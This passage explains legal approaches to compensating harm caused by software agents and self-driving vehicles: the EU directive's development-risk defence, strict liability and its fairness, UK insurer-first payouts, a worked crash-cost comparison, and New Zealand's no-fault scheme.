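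Foreseeability also matters here, because the manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may restrict this defence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a claimant who lost €1,800 to a wrong debt notice would need to rely on other laws.

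### Paying for harm nobody could prevent

Under strict liability, someone may owe compensation even after taking every reasonable precaution. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that tort law in the US and elsewhere usually reserves this for abnormally dangerous activities. Strict liability can be useful for software agents because their unpredictability makes it hard to prove that more care would have prevented a particular harm.

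Punishing a company for something it could not have prevented would be unfair, but compensation is about who should bear the cost of an injury. It is often fairer for a company that profits from running a system to bear that cost than a passer-by who gained nothing. The company can also spread the cost across its customers. If it has to pay for every injury, it has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of, or to use the system less where it is dangerous.

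Victims may also need money long before an investigation is finished. In the UK, as Interface describes, insurers promptly compensate people hurt by self-driving vehicles and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The dispute about whether the harm was preventable still takes place, but the injured person doesn't have to wait for it or pay for the experts.

Strict liability could discourage a safer system if its competitors face a more lenient rule. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes and must pay for the 60 that involved negligence. A driverless fleet covering the same distance has only 70 crashes, but its operator must pay for all of them. The operator has a larger bill even though the fleet causes fewer injuries. If the fleet had 32 crashes, its operator would pay less than the human drivers even under the stricter rule.

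Lawmakers can avoid this difference by compensating victims in the same way whether a person or a machine was driving. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme covers injuries without proof of fault, so a victim doesn't need to show that anyone could have prevented the accident. But under such a scheme, a careless company may pay little more than a careful one unless regulators fine it or adjust its contributions.
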